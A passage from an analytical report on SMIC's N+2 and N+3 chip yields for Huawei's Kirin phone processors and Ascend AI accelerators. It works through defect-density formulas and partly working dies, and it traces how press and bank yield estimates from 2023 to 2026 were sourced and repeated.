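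Besides clustering, another possible explanation is losses that have nothing to do with area, which affect small and large dies equally. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, treats die yield as one factor among several, alongside losses of whole wafers and failures in testing. If losses unrelated to area removed 15% of both products (an invented number) and the remaining defects were random, a 20% Ascend yield would correspond to a 63% yield on the 137 mm² phone chip. The range may also be wide because it covers several Kirin models, or a yield that rose over time.

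The Financial Times's 40% fits the phone figures less well. It implies a phone yield of 83% with random defects, 80% with an α of 2, and 76% with an α of 1, the strongest clustering that Du and colleagues consider. If SMIC's phone chips really yield no more than 70%, then 40% is too high for fully working Ascend dies. This only modestly supports the 20% estimate, because CSIS supplied both the 20% and the 70% and may have got them from the same people.

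The choice of formula also affects the implied defect density. Semiconductor Digest gives the negative binomial version of the inversion, which the American industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted:

D = α × (Y^(−1/α) − 1) / A

For a 20% Ascend yield and an α of 2, this formula gives a defect density of 0.37 instead of 0.24. The number of good dies per wafer is the same, but SMIC's defect density appears about 50% higher. Defect densities from two sources are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

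### The comparison with Nvidia at TSMC

CSIS doesn't give the name or die size of the Nvidia chip behind its benchmark of 41.5% defect-free dies. Nvidia's large 7nm chip of 2020 was the A100, which has an 826 mm² die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. The origin of the 41.5% is less clear, but a figure that precise may well come from a calculation based on an assumed defect density rather than a count of real dies.

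The 41.5% yield is at least reasonable. If defects are random, that yield on an 826 mm² die implies a defect density of about 0.106. TSMC's reported 0.09 would have given 47.5%, and the 0.13 that Feng and Ma assumed for early 7nm production would have given 34%. CSIS also reports a yield above 90% for Apple's A12, a phone processor made on the same TSMC process. AnandTech's *TechInsights Publishes Apple A12 Die Shot* gives the A12's area as 83.27 mm², and a die of that size yields 91.5% at a density of 0.106. CSIS's two TSMC figures therefore fit a single defect density without assuming that defects cluster.

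Even TSMC had difficulty making large dies. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of wafer-sized chips, estimates that only around 60% of 510 mm² dies are defect-free at 0.09 defects per square centimetre.

Comparing SMIC's 20% yield with TSMC's 41.5% understates the gap between them, because the A100's die is a quarter larger than the Ascend's. At TSMC's defect density of 0.106, a 910B die would have yielded 49%, or 39 good dies per wafer, about two and a half times SMIC's 16. CSIS's definitions understate the gap a little further, because the Nvidia figure includes only dies with no defects, whereas the Ascend figure also includes dies whose defects don't affect performance.

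The Financial Times's 40% yield, by contrast, implies a defect density of 0.14, almost the same as Feng and Ma's assumption for early TSMC production. SMIC could have reached that density after more than three years of making 7nm chips, but that would be surprising for a plant short of inspection tools.

### Fully working dies and usable dies

These calculations treat a die as either good or unusable. But an AI accelerator consists largely of copies of the same processing core, so a die with one or two defective cores can still be worth selling. Nvidia planned for this in the A100. The die has 128 blocks of cores and six memory controllers, but the product uses only 108 blocks and five controllers, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Rounds Out “Ampere” Lineup With Two New Accelerators*. No A100 on sale needed a perfect die, so 41.5% is a poor estimate of the share of dies Nvidia could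 sell.

The difference between the two counts can be very large. *100x Defect Tolerance*, by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, gives the example of a wafer with 72 dies, each 814 mm² and similar to Nvidia's H100. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the wafer has about 59 defects. If each one disables a single 6.2 mm² core, about 0.6% of the silicon is lost. If the same defects are scattered at random, only about 32 of the 72 dies would have no defects, according to the Poisson formula.

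The same thing can happen on paper to a die the size of the 910B. Take a defect density of 0.24, which gives a strict yield of 20%, and assume that:

- the die has 32 identical cores, like the original Ascend 910, and they fill 60% of its area;
- defects land at random, and one that hits a core disables only that core;
- a defect anywhere in the other 40% of the area kills the die.

The 60% is invented, and real dies also have some spare circuitry outside the cores. An average of 0.64 defects land in the vulnerable 40%, so 52.5% of dies escape damage there. Across the 32 cores the average is 0.97. All the cores work on 38.1% of dies, exactly one is dead on 37.3%, and two are dead on 17.7%. The yield then depends on how many working cores a buyer insists on:

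| Working cores required | Yield | Usable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 20% | 16 |
| At least 31 | 40% | 32 |
| At least 30 | 49% | 39 |
| Any number | 53% | 42 |

Accepting dies with one dead core doubles the yield without any change in manufacturing. Most of the possible gain comes from allowing that first dead core. Allowing more can't raise the yield above 53%, because the remaining dies have a defect in a part that Huawei can't switch off.

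In this example, counting partly working dies, as CSIS suspected the Financial Times's sources had done, raises the yield from 20% to exactly the reported 40%. The exact match is a coincidence, because the result depends on how much of the die the cores fill. Accepting one dead core would raise the yield to 33% if the cores filled 40% of the die, and to 45% if they filled 75%. Still, CSIS's explanation doesn't require Huawei to accept badly damaged dies, and the two estimates could describe the same wafers.

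Huawei may already sell the 910B with some cores switched off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the second-generation Ascend 910 has fewer AI cores than the first. It suggested that Huawei either kept the die about the same size but couldn't activate every core because of low yields, or switched to a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer. The measured area of 665.61 mm² rules out a smaller die but doesn't prove that low yields were the reason, since Huawei could have used the extra area for other circuits. If the 910B does have spare cores, some of the 16 dies that CSIS counts as fully functional contain a defective core, and SMIC's true defect density is higher than 0.24.

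## Outside estimates of SMIC's 7nm-class yield

About ten yield figures for SMIC's N+2 process have become public since September 2023, ranging from 10% to 70%. Most go back to one or two anonymous people or to a bank's forecasting model. The figures disagree less than they seem to, because some describe phone chips and others Ascend dies, and people who quote a yield don't always mean fully working dies.

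### Guesses about a phone chip

The first guesses were about the Kirin 9000S in the Mate 60 Pro, which Huawei launched in August 2023. Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, for SemiAnalysis, that the 10% yield suggested by unnamed "pundits" was nonsense meant to play down the chip. They cited what they described as hearsay from contacts in China that yield was good and that the defect density was about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly double that of TSMC's N5 and N6.

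A defect density of 0.14 would give a yield of 86% on the 107 mm² Kirin die. The same density would give 39% on an Ascend 910B die, almost exactly the yield the Financial Times reported 17 months later. But the Financial Times put the Ascend yield at only 20% in early 2024, so the 2023 rumour was probably too optimistic, or SMIC was losing chips in ways defect density doesn't capture. Patel and his co-authors pointed to parametric yield, the share of otherwise working chips that meet their speed and power targets, as the more important unknown.

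They also offered some physical evidence. In TechInsights' images, the transistors and lower wiring looked clean and uniform, and posts on Chinese forums suggested that different Mate 60 Pros performed similarly. A company with poor parametric yield can loosen its standards and sell chips that vary more in performance. They thought this had happened with a Samsung-made Qualcomm processor, whose performance differed by more than 10% between phones. But Huawei could have kept its standards and discarded more chips, and its phones would have performed just as consistently.

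American officials doubted SMIC's yields but gave no numbers. Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department told a House panel in December 2023 that yields might not "match the market of the device", according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker SMIC potentially broke US law* reported that her colleague Alan Estevez called the process "low-yield" in March 2024. TechInsights, by contrast, thought SMIC could now manufacture at scale on a process that had previously had yield problems.

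Phone sales are better evidence of yield than any of these opinions. CSIS's 2023 commentary *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* suggested that phones with 7nm chips might be only a small fraction of Huawei's range. But CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cited projections of about 20 million such phones in 2023. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers reported that the company expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with processors made by SMIC.

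Volumes like these rule out a 10% yield. A wafer holds about 600 dies the size of the Kirin 9000S, and CSIS put SMIC's 7nm production at 20,000 wafers a month around the end of 2024. That is about 143 million phone dies a year. Even if SMIC made nothing else on the line, 42% of them would have to work to supply 60 million phones. At a 10% yield, the line could have supplied only 14 million. The 42% minimum is rough because the 60 million is a projection and Huawei may have had some older TSMC-made phone chips in stock.

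Phone sales are much weaker evidence about Ascend's yield, because they could be strong even if that yield were poor. Huawei could have sold phones in volume with a phone-chip yield of either 42% or 90%. If defects are random, 42% corresponds to a yield of about 0.5% on the much larger Ascend die, and 90% to 52%. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because yields on large dies were poor and phone processors made better business sense.

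### Where the Ascend figures began

The first widely repeated figure for the Ascend 910B came from ChosunBiz, a South Korean business daily, on 27 June 2024. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) summarised the article the next day, reporting that the yield was still around 20% after more than half a year of mass production. SMIC had hoped to make 500,000 910Bs a year but missed that goal because equipment kept failing and spare parts were hard to get. According to Asia Times, The Information had reported problems making the chip two days before the ChosunBiz article.

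The meaning of ChosunBiz's 20% figure is uncertain. For *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware ran the Korean text through several automatic translators. Some translated the key phrase as four out of five chips being defective, and others as four out of five having defects. In the second case, Huawei could still sell many of those chips with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware preferred this reading because it thought a total yield of 20% would make no financial sense. That isn't a strong argument, since Huawei had few other sources of AI chips and strong political backing to make its own.

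In November 2024, Potkin reported in the Reuters article *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* that the 910C had a yield of around 20%, citing one person briefed on the results. The same article gave a yield of about 50% for the SMIC-made 910B. Potkin defined yield as the proportion of chips that come off the line fully functional.

These two figures are difficult to reconcile, because a 910C contains two 910B dies. If half of all 910B dies worked fully, Huawei could test them, pair the good ones and lose only the packages that failed in assembly. SMIC's defect density would also have to be about 0.10, matching TSMC's on Nvidia's large chips in 2020. SMIC is unlikely to have achieved that while short of inspection tools, so the 50% probably includes partly working dies, however the article defines yield.

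The Financial Times followed in February 2025 with an estimate of close to 40%, and CSIS estimated 20% in March. Two banks then estimated about 30%. Saleem's *Mizuho* quotes analyst Vijay Rakesh, who gave that figure for SMIC's yield in a note mainly about Nvidia. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes a table from a Morgan Stanley report that a social media user had posted. The table forecast a yield of 30% for the 910B in 2025 and 70% by 2027.

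| Published | Origin of the figure | Chip | Figure | Kind of source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Unnamed commentators, cited by Patel and colleagues | Kirin 9000S | 10% | Unknown | Not stated |
| Sept 2023 | SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | N+2 generally | 0.14 defects per cm² | Contacts in China | Defects, not dies |
| June 2024 | ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | Ascend 910B | About 20% | Press report | Disputed translation |
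| Nov 2024 | Reuters (Potkin) | Ascend 910C | About 20% | One person briefed on results | "Fully functional" chips |
| Nov 2024 | Reuters (Potkin) | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Anonymous sources | "Fully functional" chips, but doubtful |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times, via Wccftech | Huawei's latest AI chips | Close to 40% | Two people with knowledge of the matter | "Functional" chips |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | One source, supported by others | Fully working dies |
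| March 2025 | CSIS | Huawei phone processors | 50–70% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Spring 2025 | Mizuho, via Saleem | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Bank estimate, press account only | Not stated |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | Ascend 910B | 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | Bank model, press account only | Not stated |

Many other articles give yield figures, but they mostly repeat the ones in the table, sometimes crediting the wrong source. Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite*, for example, credits the 20% to a report by the market research firm TrendForce, but TrendForce's news desk, which operates separately from its analysts, had only summarised ChosunBiz. A reader who found both articles might mistake them for two separate estimates that agree.

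Repeating estimates can also create a trend that no source reported. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, compared Reuters' 20% with the Financial Times' 40% and concluded that Huawei had doubled the 910C's yield since the Reuters report. The Financial Times had described a doubling over about a year. Reuters had published its figure only three months earlier, although Tsai and Li date it to September 2024. Combining the two anonymously sourced figures makes the improvement seem much faster than either newspaper claimed.

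### The Financial Times against CSIS

Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% about a year before, according to the passage quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100*. Huawei's next goal was 60%, which would match the industry standard for similar chips, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025).

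CSIS's 20% came from one anonymous source. Industry sources also told CSIS that the newspaper was wrong and the true yield was still 20%. CSIS doesn't say how many of these sources there were, who employs them or whether they had seen test results. Neither CSIS nor the newspaper identifies its sources, and either group might have been passing on second-hand information, so the number of sources can't settle which figure is right.

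CSIS suggested that the Financial Times's sources had counted partly working dies, and the wording of the reports is compatible with this. The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of "functional" chips, whereas Reuters had specified "fully functional" ones.

The 60% target is stronger evidence. TSMC's early 7nm process would have missed it on a strict count, so a 60% industry standard makes most sense as the share of dies that a company can sell. If the newspaper's sources meant saleable dies when they gave the target, they probably meant the same when they gave the 40% figure.

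Huawei sells dies with different numbers of working cores. CSET found at least four models of the 910B in technical documents, with between 20 and 25 active cores and peak rates from 280 trillion to 400 trillion operations per second. CSET also believes that Huawei cut the top model from 25 active cores to 24. If the die has exactly 25 cores, as the absence of any larger model suggests, that change would have let Huawei sell dies with one defective core as its top model.

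This supports CSIS's explanation of the discrepancy but weakens its claim that customers have little interest in degraded Ascends. Huawei might still have trouble selling the lower grades, but it wouldn't have to scrap every die with a dead core.

If the die has 25 cores rather than 32, and they again fill 60% of its area (a made-up figure), a strict yield of 20% still rises to about 40% when one dead core is allowed and to 52% when five are. The latter is close to the 50% that Reuters gave for the 910B. CSIS, the Financial Times and Reuters could therefore all have been describing similar wafers.

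The lower Reuters figure for the 910C might have a similar explanation. CSET found that early documents for the top 910C specified 50 cores, which would require two dies with all 25 cores working on each. Huawei later reduced the number, so it isn't clear which version Potkin's source meant. The 910C was also still at the sample stage in November 2024, and a low yield would be unsurprising at that stage.

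However, CSIS's explanation accounts for the newspaper's 40% figure but not for the doubling from 20%. If the newspaper's sources included dies with one dead core in both years, their 20% for early 2024 would correspond to only about 8% fully working dies, using the same assumptions. The yield of fully working dies would then have more than doubled to reach CSIS's 20% in early 2025, but CSIS's sources said that the yield "remains" at 20%. Either they missed a real improvement, or the newspaper's sources compared an old figure for fully working dies with a new one that included dies with one dead core.

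CSIS is more convincing on fully working dies, mainly because it defined what it was counting and because a 40% yield of such dies fits poorly with its estimate for phone chips. The Financial Times may well have been right about dies that Huawei could sell in some form.

### Who could know the yield

The engineers at SMIC and HiSilicon who see wafers' electrical test results are best placed to know the yield. Packaging plants know how many good dies reach them. Equipment suppliers know which tools a factory has and may hear about its yield from the engineers they work with, while customers see only the finished accelerators. These reports describe only one source, Potkin's for the 910C, as having been briefed on results.

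Sources may also have reasons to slant their estimates. Huawei benefits when Chinese buyers believe it can deliver, so its staff might quote the most flattering count. Officials defending export controls would rather hear that yields are low. People who want stricter controls may prefer to hear that yields are high. Patel, Ahmad and Xie used their favourable view of SMIC to argue that the existing controls were failing, then listed tougher measures. None of this shows that a particular number is wrong, but a figure is more persuasive when its source doesn't benefit from it.

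The banks' estimates add little independent evidence. Both banks assume a 30% yield as one input to their forecasts of units or revenue, and the press accounts don't explain how either chose that figure. It is halfway between CSIS's 20% and the Financial Times's 40%. The banks may have had separate information, or they may have taken the midpoint of those two estimates.

Relying on press accounts is also risky. Zafar gives SMIC's expected 2025 revenue from these chips as 58.5 million yuan and the price of a 910B as 50,000 yuan. At that price, the revenue would cover only 1,170 chips, yet the same table lists SMIC as processing 7,000 wafers a month for Ascend. The revenue figure is evidently missing some zeros, and billions would be more plausible. The yield percentages may be correct, but without Morgan Stanley's own text there is no way to tell what they measure.

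Evidence from customers is more concrete but harder to interpret. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 910Bs in 2024 and had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to Potkin. Low yield could have caused the shortfall, but so could the equipment failures that ChosunBiz reported, a shortage of memory, or Huawei's decision to serve government and other strategic customers first.

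Total output alone can't establish the yield either. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take around 13,000 wafers a month at a yield of 20%, 8,700 at 30%, or 6,500 at 40%, all within the capacity that CSIS reported. To work out the yield, an analyst would also have to know how many wafers SMIC gave to Ascend, and that number is as uncertain as the yield.

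Actual shipments are an even weaker guide to SMIC's yield, because many of the Ascends that Huawei has sold contain dies made by TSMC. Strong Ascend sales might not reflect it at all.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast and the news of 2026

Morgan Stanley's 70% is the highest yield figure for Ascend and the only forecast. If only defect-free dies count, SMIC would have to cut its defect density from 0.18 to 0.05 per square centimetre in about two years to reach 70% on a die the size of the 910B's. Patel, Ahmad and Xie put the defect density of TSMC's N5 and N6 at roughly 0.07 in 2023, which would give a yield of 63% on the same die. SMIC would therefore need a lower defect density than TSMC had on those processes, with worse equipment.

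The forecast is more plausible if Morgan Stanley counts usable dies. Under the same assumptions about cores, a defect density of about 0.11 would be enough for 70% of dies to have at most one dead core. TSMC reached that level on its early 7nm process, so SMIC might too.

CSIS reported that SMIC's main 7nm plant had bought unused American equipment, including inspection tools, from other Chinese factories in a deal completed in the first quarter of 2025. It expected these tools and higher production volume to raise the yield well above 20%. Its 20% estimate describes the plant before most of that equipment could have had much effect.

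A steady rise from 30% in 2025 to 70% in 2027 would put the yield near 50% in 2026. Public reporting from 2026 is too vague to confirm this. SMIC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. According to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026), the Chinese news site Sina attributed the drop to low yields of 7nm-class chips, while SMIC attributed it to depreciation on its new factories.

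SMIC's explanation is at least partly right, because its depreciation costs were rising quickly and it expected them to rise by about another 30% in 2026. Even if low yields did hurt the margin, N+2 may not have been responsible. Huawei launched its first phones with N+3 processors in the same quarter, and some of the losses could have come from starting production on the newer process.

SMIC's later financial results don't make its 7nm yield any clearer. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that net profit nearly tripled from a year earlier to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. Better 7nm yields might have contributed, but full factories and higher prices are enough to explain much of the gain. Most of SMIC's business is in older chips. If SemiAnalysis was right that SMIC would have an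 advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, its advanced lines made up only about a tenth of its total capacity by wafer area.

3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes to SemiAnalysis a 2026 scenario in which SMIC devotes half its advanced capacity to Ascend and makes over 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter, at a yield below 50%. These numbers are inconsistent. Half of the article's forecast capacity of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026 would hold about 7.2 million dies per quarter, so 5 million good ones would require a yield of almost 70%. The article appears to have mixed up parts of different scenarios, and the yield it gives is in any case a forecast rather than a result.

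Huawei's choice of smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI attributes to yield, suggests that the company didn't count on yield improving rapidly. But designers settle a die's size long before the chip goes on sale, so the choice reflects what Huawei expected in about 2024 or 2025 rather than SMIC's actual yield in 2026.

The 950 series has also made Morgan Stanley's forecast harder to test. The bank expected SMIC to switch its Ascend production from the 910B to the 910C in 2026, but Huawei's new accelerators use N+3 dies instead. If SMIC makes fewer of the older dies, even a 70% yield on them would matter less.

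The last traceable yield percentages for N+2 seem to date from 2025. The best-supported range for fully working 910B-size dies is 20 to 30% between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the evidence is stronger for the lower end than the upper. If dies with a few dead cores are also counted, 40 to 50% is plausible for the same period. The yield has probably risen since then, but the reporting from 2026 doesn't show by how much.

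## Outside estimates of SMIC's 5nm-class yield

There is much less evidence on the yield of N+3, which many analysts call 5nm-class, than on that of N+2. The three estimates in circulation are around 30%, 60 to 70%, and a third of TSMC's yield. All three predate the first N+3 phone, which went on sale in late 2025, and none seems to come from anyone who had seen test results.

### "A third of TSMC's yield"

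This comparison comes from a February 2024 Financial Times article about SMIC's plans to make 5nm chips for Huawei. In the text reposted by Today in the Markets, SMIC's yield was less than one-third of TSMC's, with yield defined as "the number of chips considered good enough to ship to customers". The newspaper didn't specify a process. The preceding sentence was about prices for both 5nm and 7nm, but SMIC had no 5nm chip on sale at the time. Tom's Hardware, in *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, and Asia Times both took the comparison to be about 7nm.

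A third of TSMC's yield looks too low for Huawei's 7nm phone chips. More than 90% of TSMC's small dies work, so a third would be about 30%, but Huawei's projected phone sales for 2024 would have required at least 42%. The ratio fits the Ascend 910B better. TSMC would have achieved about 50% on a die of that size, and a third of that is about 17%, close to the 20% that ChosunBiz reported a few months later. The Financial Times mentioned the 910B two paragraphs before giving the ratio, so its sources may have meant that chip.

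The ratio reappeared in March 2025, this time explicitly about 5nm. Park Yoo-ak of the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities expected SMIC's 5nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's and its price to be 50% higher. The Korean press article that quoted Park, which Nenni posted in translation in *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, put TSMC's 5nm yield at over 90% and SMIC's expected yield at around 30%. Park is the only named analyst behind any of the three figures, but Park's quoted forecast was a ratio, so the 30% may be the newspaper's own calculation.

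Park's two numbers closely resemble those in the Financial Times a year earlier, which reported that SMIC was charging 40 to 50% more than TSMC and getting less than a third of TSMC's yield. Park may have arrived at them independently, but an old 7nm figure could also have ended up in a 5nm forecast. The Korean article's technical explanation was also weak. It attributed the low yield to DUV needing at least four exposures where EUV needs one or two. The teardown by Ahmad and Wagner instead points to spacer patterning, which doesn't rely on repeated exposures.

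The tipster @Jukanlosreve then posted Kiwoom's forecast on X, and Wccftech and TrendForce repeated it. The post also linked the 5nm process to mass production of the Ascend 910C, which actually uses 7nm dies. Wccftech changed "one-third of TSMC's" to a yield of "33 percent", which would be correct only if every TSMC die worked. Two days after the post, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated the one-third figure and credited Wccftech.

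An earlier version of the 30% figure appeared in February 2024, when Asia Times reported that unnamed chip engineers thought SMIC might manage yields of 50% at 7nm and 30 to 40% at 5nm. It attributed the same 5nm range to a technology writer at Wccftech. Neither the engineers nor the writer was describing actual production.

### The rumour of 60 to 70%

The highest estimate, 60–70 percent, came from Fixed Focus Digital, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo, around the middle of 2025. Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reported the claim and a rebuttal from @Jukanlosreve, whose unnamed source in China said the tipster had made it up. Neither Fixed Focus Digital nor @Jukanlosreve offered evidence.

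Sohail doubted the claim because SMIC had no product to show for such a good yield. Huawei had recently launched a laptop with a supposedly 5nm chip, but LaPedus reports in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights found SMIC had made it on its older 7nm process. The Kirin 9030 appeared a few months later, so SMIC must have been making N+3 test wafers by the time of the rumour. That makes the claim a little less far-fetched, but a working process can have almost any yield.

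| Published | Origin | Figure | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Financial Times, via Today in the Markets | Less than a third of TSMC's | Anonymous sources; probably about 7nm |
| Feb 2024 | Asia Times | 30–40% | Unnamed engineers and a technology writer |
| March 2025 | Kiwoom Securities | Less than a third of TSMC's | Named analyst, forecasting |
| Spring 2025 | Korean press, via Nenni | Around 30% | Probably the newspaper's arithmetic |
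| Mid-2025 | Fixed Focus Digital, via Sohail | 60–70% | Social-media rumour, disputed |

None of these sources gave a die size. TSMC's 90% is realistic only for a small chip, so the figures make most sense for a phone processor. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², and the yield formula can convert a yield on that chip into one for a 400 mm² die, the size that Epoch AI gives for the Ascend 950:

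| Kirin 9030 yield | Defects per cm² (random) | 400 mm² die, random defects | 400 mm² die, clustered (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.86 | 3% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 23% | 30% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 36% | 41% |

If defects were random, a 30% yield on the phone chip would imply only about five good Ascend dies per wafer, enough for two accelerators. To make the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, SMIC would then need more than 35,000 wafers a month, close to the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis expected for SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. If defects were clustered, it would need only about 13,000. A 30% yield therefore isn't impossible, but it looks low for 2026, especially as Huawei can also sell some partly working dies.

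### What 2026 has added

No yield percentage for N+3 seems to have become public since the Kirin 9030 went on sale. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis assumes a 70% yield for phone chips, but that figure is for the earlier Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip.

The physical evidence gives reason to expect yield problems. TechInsights warned about the tight metal pitch, and Ahmad and Wagner describe N+3 as less mature than TSMC's N6. They also report that two of the Kirin 9030's three types of processor core couldn't hold their rated maximum speed, which they attribute to limits on heat, power or stability. If SMIC had trouble making chips that reached their speed targets, Huawei could have accepted slower ones instead of discarding them, and the yield would make the process look better than it is.

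Huawei kept the Kirin 9030 almost the same size as its predecessor and used N+3's higher density to add processor cores and larger caches. A smaller die would have produced more good dies from each wafer. A company expecting a very low yield would probably have chosen the smaller die, though a flagship phone also has to be faster than last year's.

The next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in the Mate 90 Pro Max in autumn 2026. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open and found two dies bonded together. The upper die does most of the computing and is on N+3, while the lower one holds the cache and the input and output circuits and is on N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Using N+3 for only one die saves wafers on the newer process, which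 would make equal sense if N+3 yield were poor or if N+3 capacity were simply scarce.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Epoch AI believes Huawei cut its compute dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² to improve yield. At the 0.24 defects per square centimetre that CSIS's estimate implies for N+2, the smaller die would yield about 38% instead of 20%. A wafer also holds about 143 of the smaller dies instead of 80, so the number of good dies would rise from 16 to about 55. That is enough for 27 accelerators instead of eight, before packaging losses. Each 950 contains 40% less compute silicon than a 910C, so the amount of working silicon per wafer would only roughly double.

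N+3's real defect density is unknown, and all of these numbers except the die counts depend on it. It could easily be higher than N+2's, because the process is newer and adds a spacer cycle in its lowest metal layer. Huawei can tolerate some increase because the die is smaller. At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, the die would still yield 20%, and a wafer would produce more 950s than it did 910Cs as long as the density stayed below about 0.55.

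Yield may not explain the whole reduction in die area. Standard logic cells take up about 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2, and Ahmad and Wagner found that memory takes up about 19% less. If every circuit shrank by 18%, a straight copy of the 665 mm² die would measure about 545 mm², which accounts for a little under half of the reduction. Huawei had to remove about 145 mm² more, even though it added circuits that make the 950 easier to program. Some functions may have moved to other dies. Epoch AI saw what appear to be separate input/output dies beside the two compute dies in a purported photograph of the 950PR.

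TechInsights has also come to see smaller dies as a way to make data-centre chips in China. Two months after dismissing N+3 for this purpose, it argued in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability". The two positions are compatible if the main problem is die size. But a 400 mm² die is still nearly three times the size of the Kirin 9030, and TechInsights' public summary doesn't specify how small a die would have to be.

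### Nobody has confirmed the 950's process

Epoch AI states that the 950's compute dies are on N+3, but it cites no teardown, and no laboratory seems to have published a cross-section of a die. The inference is reasonable, since N+3 is SMIC's newest process in mass production and the 950PR came out only a few months after the first N+3 phones. Still, the laptop chip that turned out to be 7nm is a reason to wait for measurements. If the 950 were also on N+2, the 38% estimate would be more reliable, because it uses a defect density from that process.

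The closest thing to a teardown is a set of software tests. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran a small program on every core of a 950PR and measured how long each took to read the same memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with distinct timing patterns, which supports the claim that the chip has two compute dies. Timing can't show how large a die is or which process was used to make it.

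Shan and Patel also report that only a fraction of the dies meet Huawei's target specification. Some have defects, and others fall short on power or performance. Huawei therefore sorts them into several versions with different core counts and cache sizes. It also sorts the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only the compute dies. Some of the versions that have appeared may exist only for testing or in simulation.

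"A fraction" could mean 20% or 80%, so it doesn't narrow the estimate much. As with the 910B, Huawei can sell some imperfect dies, so it may be able to use well over 38% of all dies even if fewer than 38% are perfect.

### N+4 would have less room for error

Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4, the successor to N+3. SMIC has published no specifications for N+4. Ahmad and Wagner considered which dimensions SMIC could still shrink with DUV and projected a density of 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about a fifth more than N+3 and similar to TSMC's N5. Epoch AI uses almost the same number.

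To get there, SMIC would have to cut the number of wiring tracks between a cell's power lines from five in N+3 to four, reduce the isolation between the two types of transistor, and bring the gates closer together. At least one more metal layer would probably need quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less process margin, so machines could drift less before dies began to fail.

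A 400 mm² die on N+4 would have about 21% more transistors than one on N+3, but a rise in defect density of just 0.05 per square centimetre would lower the yield enough to cancel the gain in working transistors per wafer. In that case, Huawei might still want N+4 for faster or more efficient chips, but it wouldn't get more total computing hardware out of SMIC's factories.

Ahmad and Wagner also sketch an N+5 that moves power wiring to the back of the wafer. This would let SMIC relax some of the tightest metal layers, which should help yield. But SMIC would also have to thin each wafer, align patterns on the back with the transistors on the front, and add metal to the back. Each of these new steps could damage the wafer.

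### Stacking multiplies the losses

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack dies instead of shrinking transistors. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies and uses hybrid bonding to join them face to face through dense copper connections. The Kirin 9050 Pro is the first chip to use LogicFolding. On the roadmap Epoch AI describes, Huawei will refine the technique in phones for several generations before first using it in an Ascend chip, the 990, in 2030.

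Phones come first partly because of yield. Both dies in a stack have to work, so if SMIC bonds them without knowing which are good, the share of working stacks is the die yield squared. Epoch AI illustrates this with the 137 mm² Kirin 9020. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density gives a yield of 12% on an 800 mm² die. About half of the two-die Kirin stacks would work, but only about 1% of the 800 mm² stacks. These figures exclude any losses from the bonding itself.

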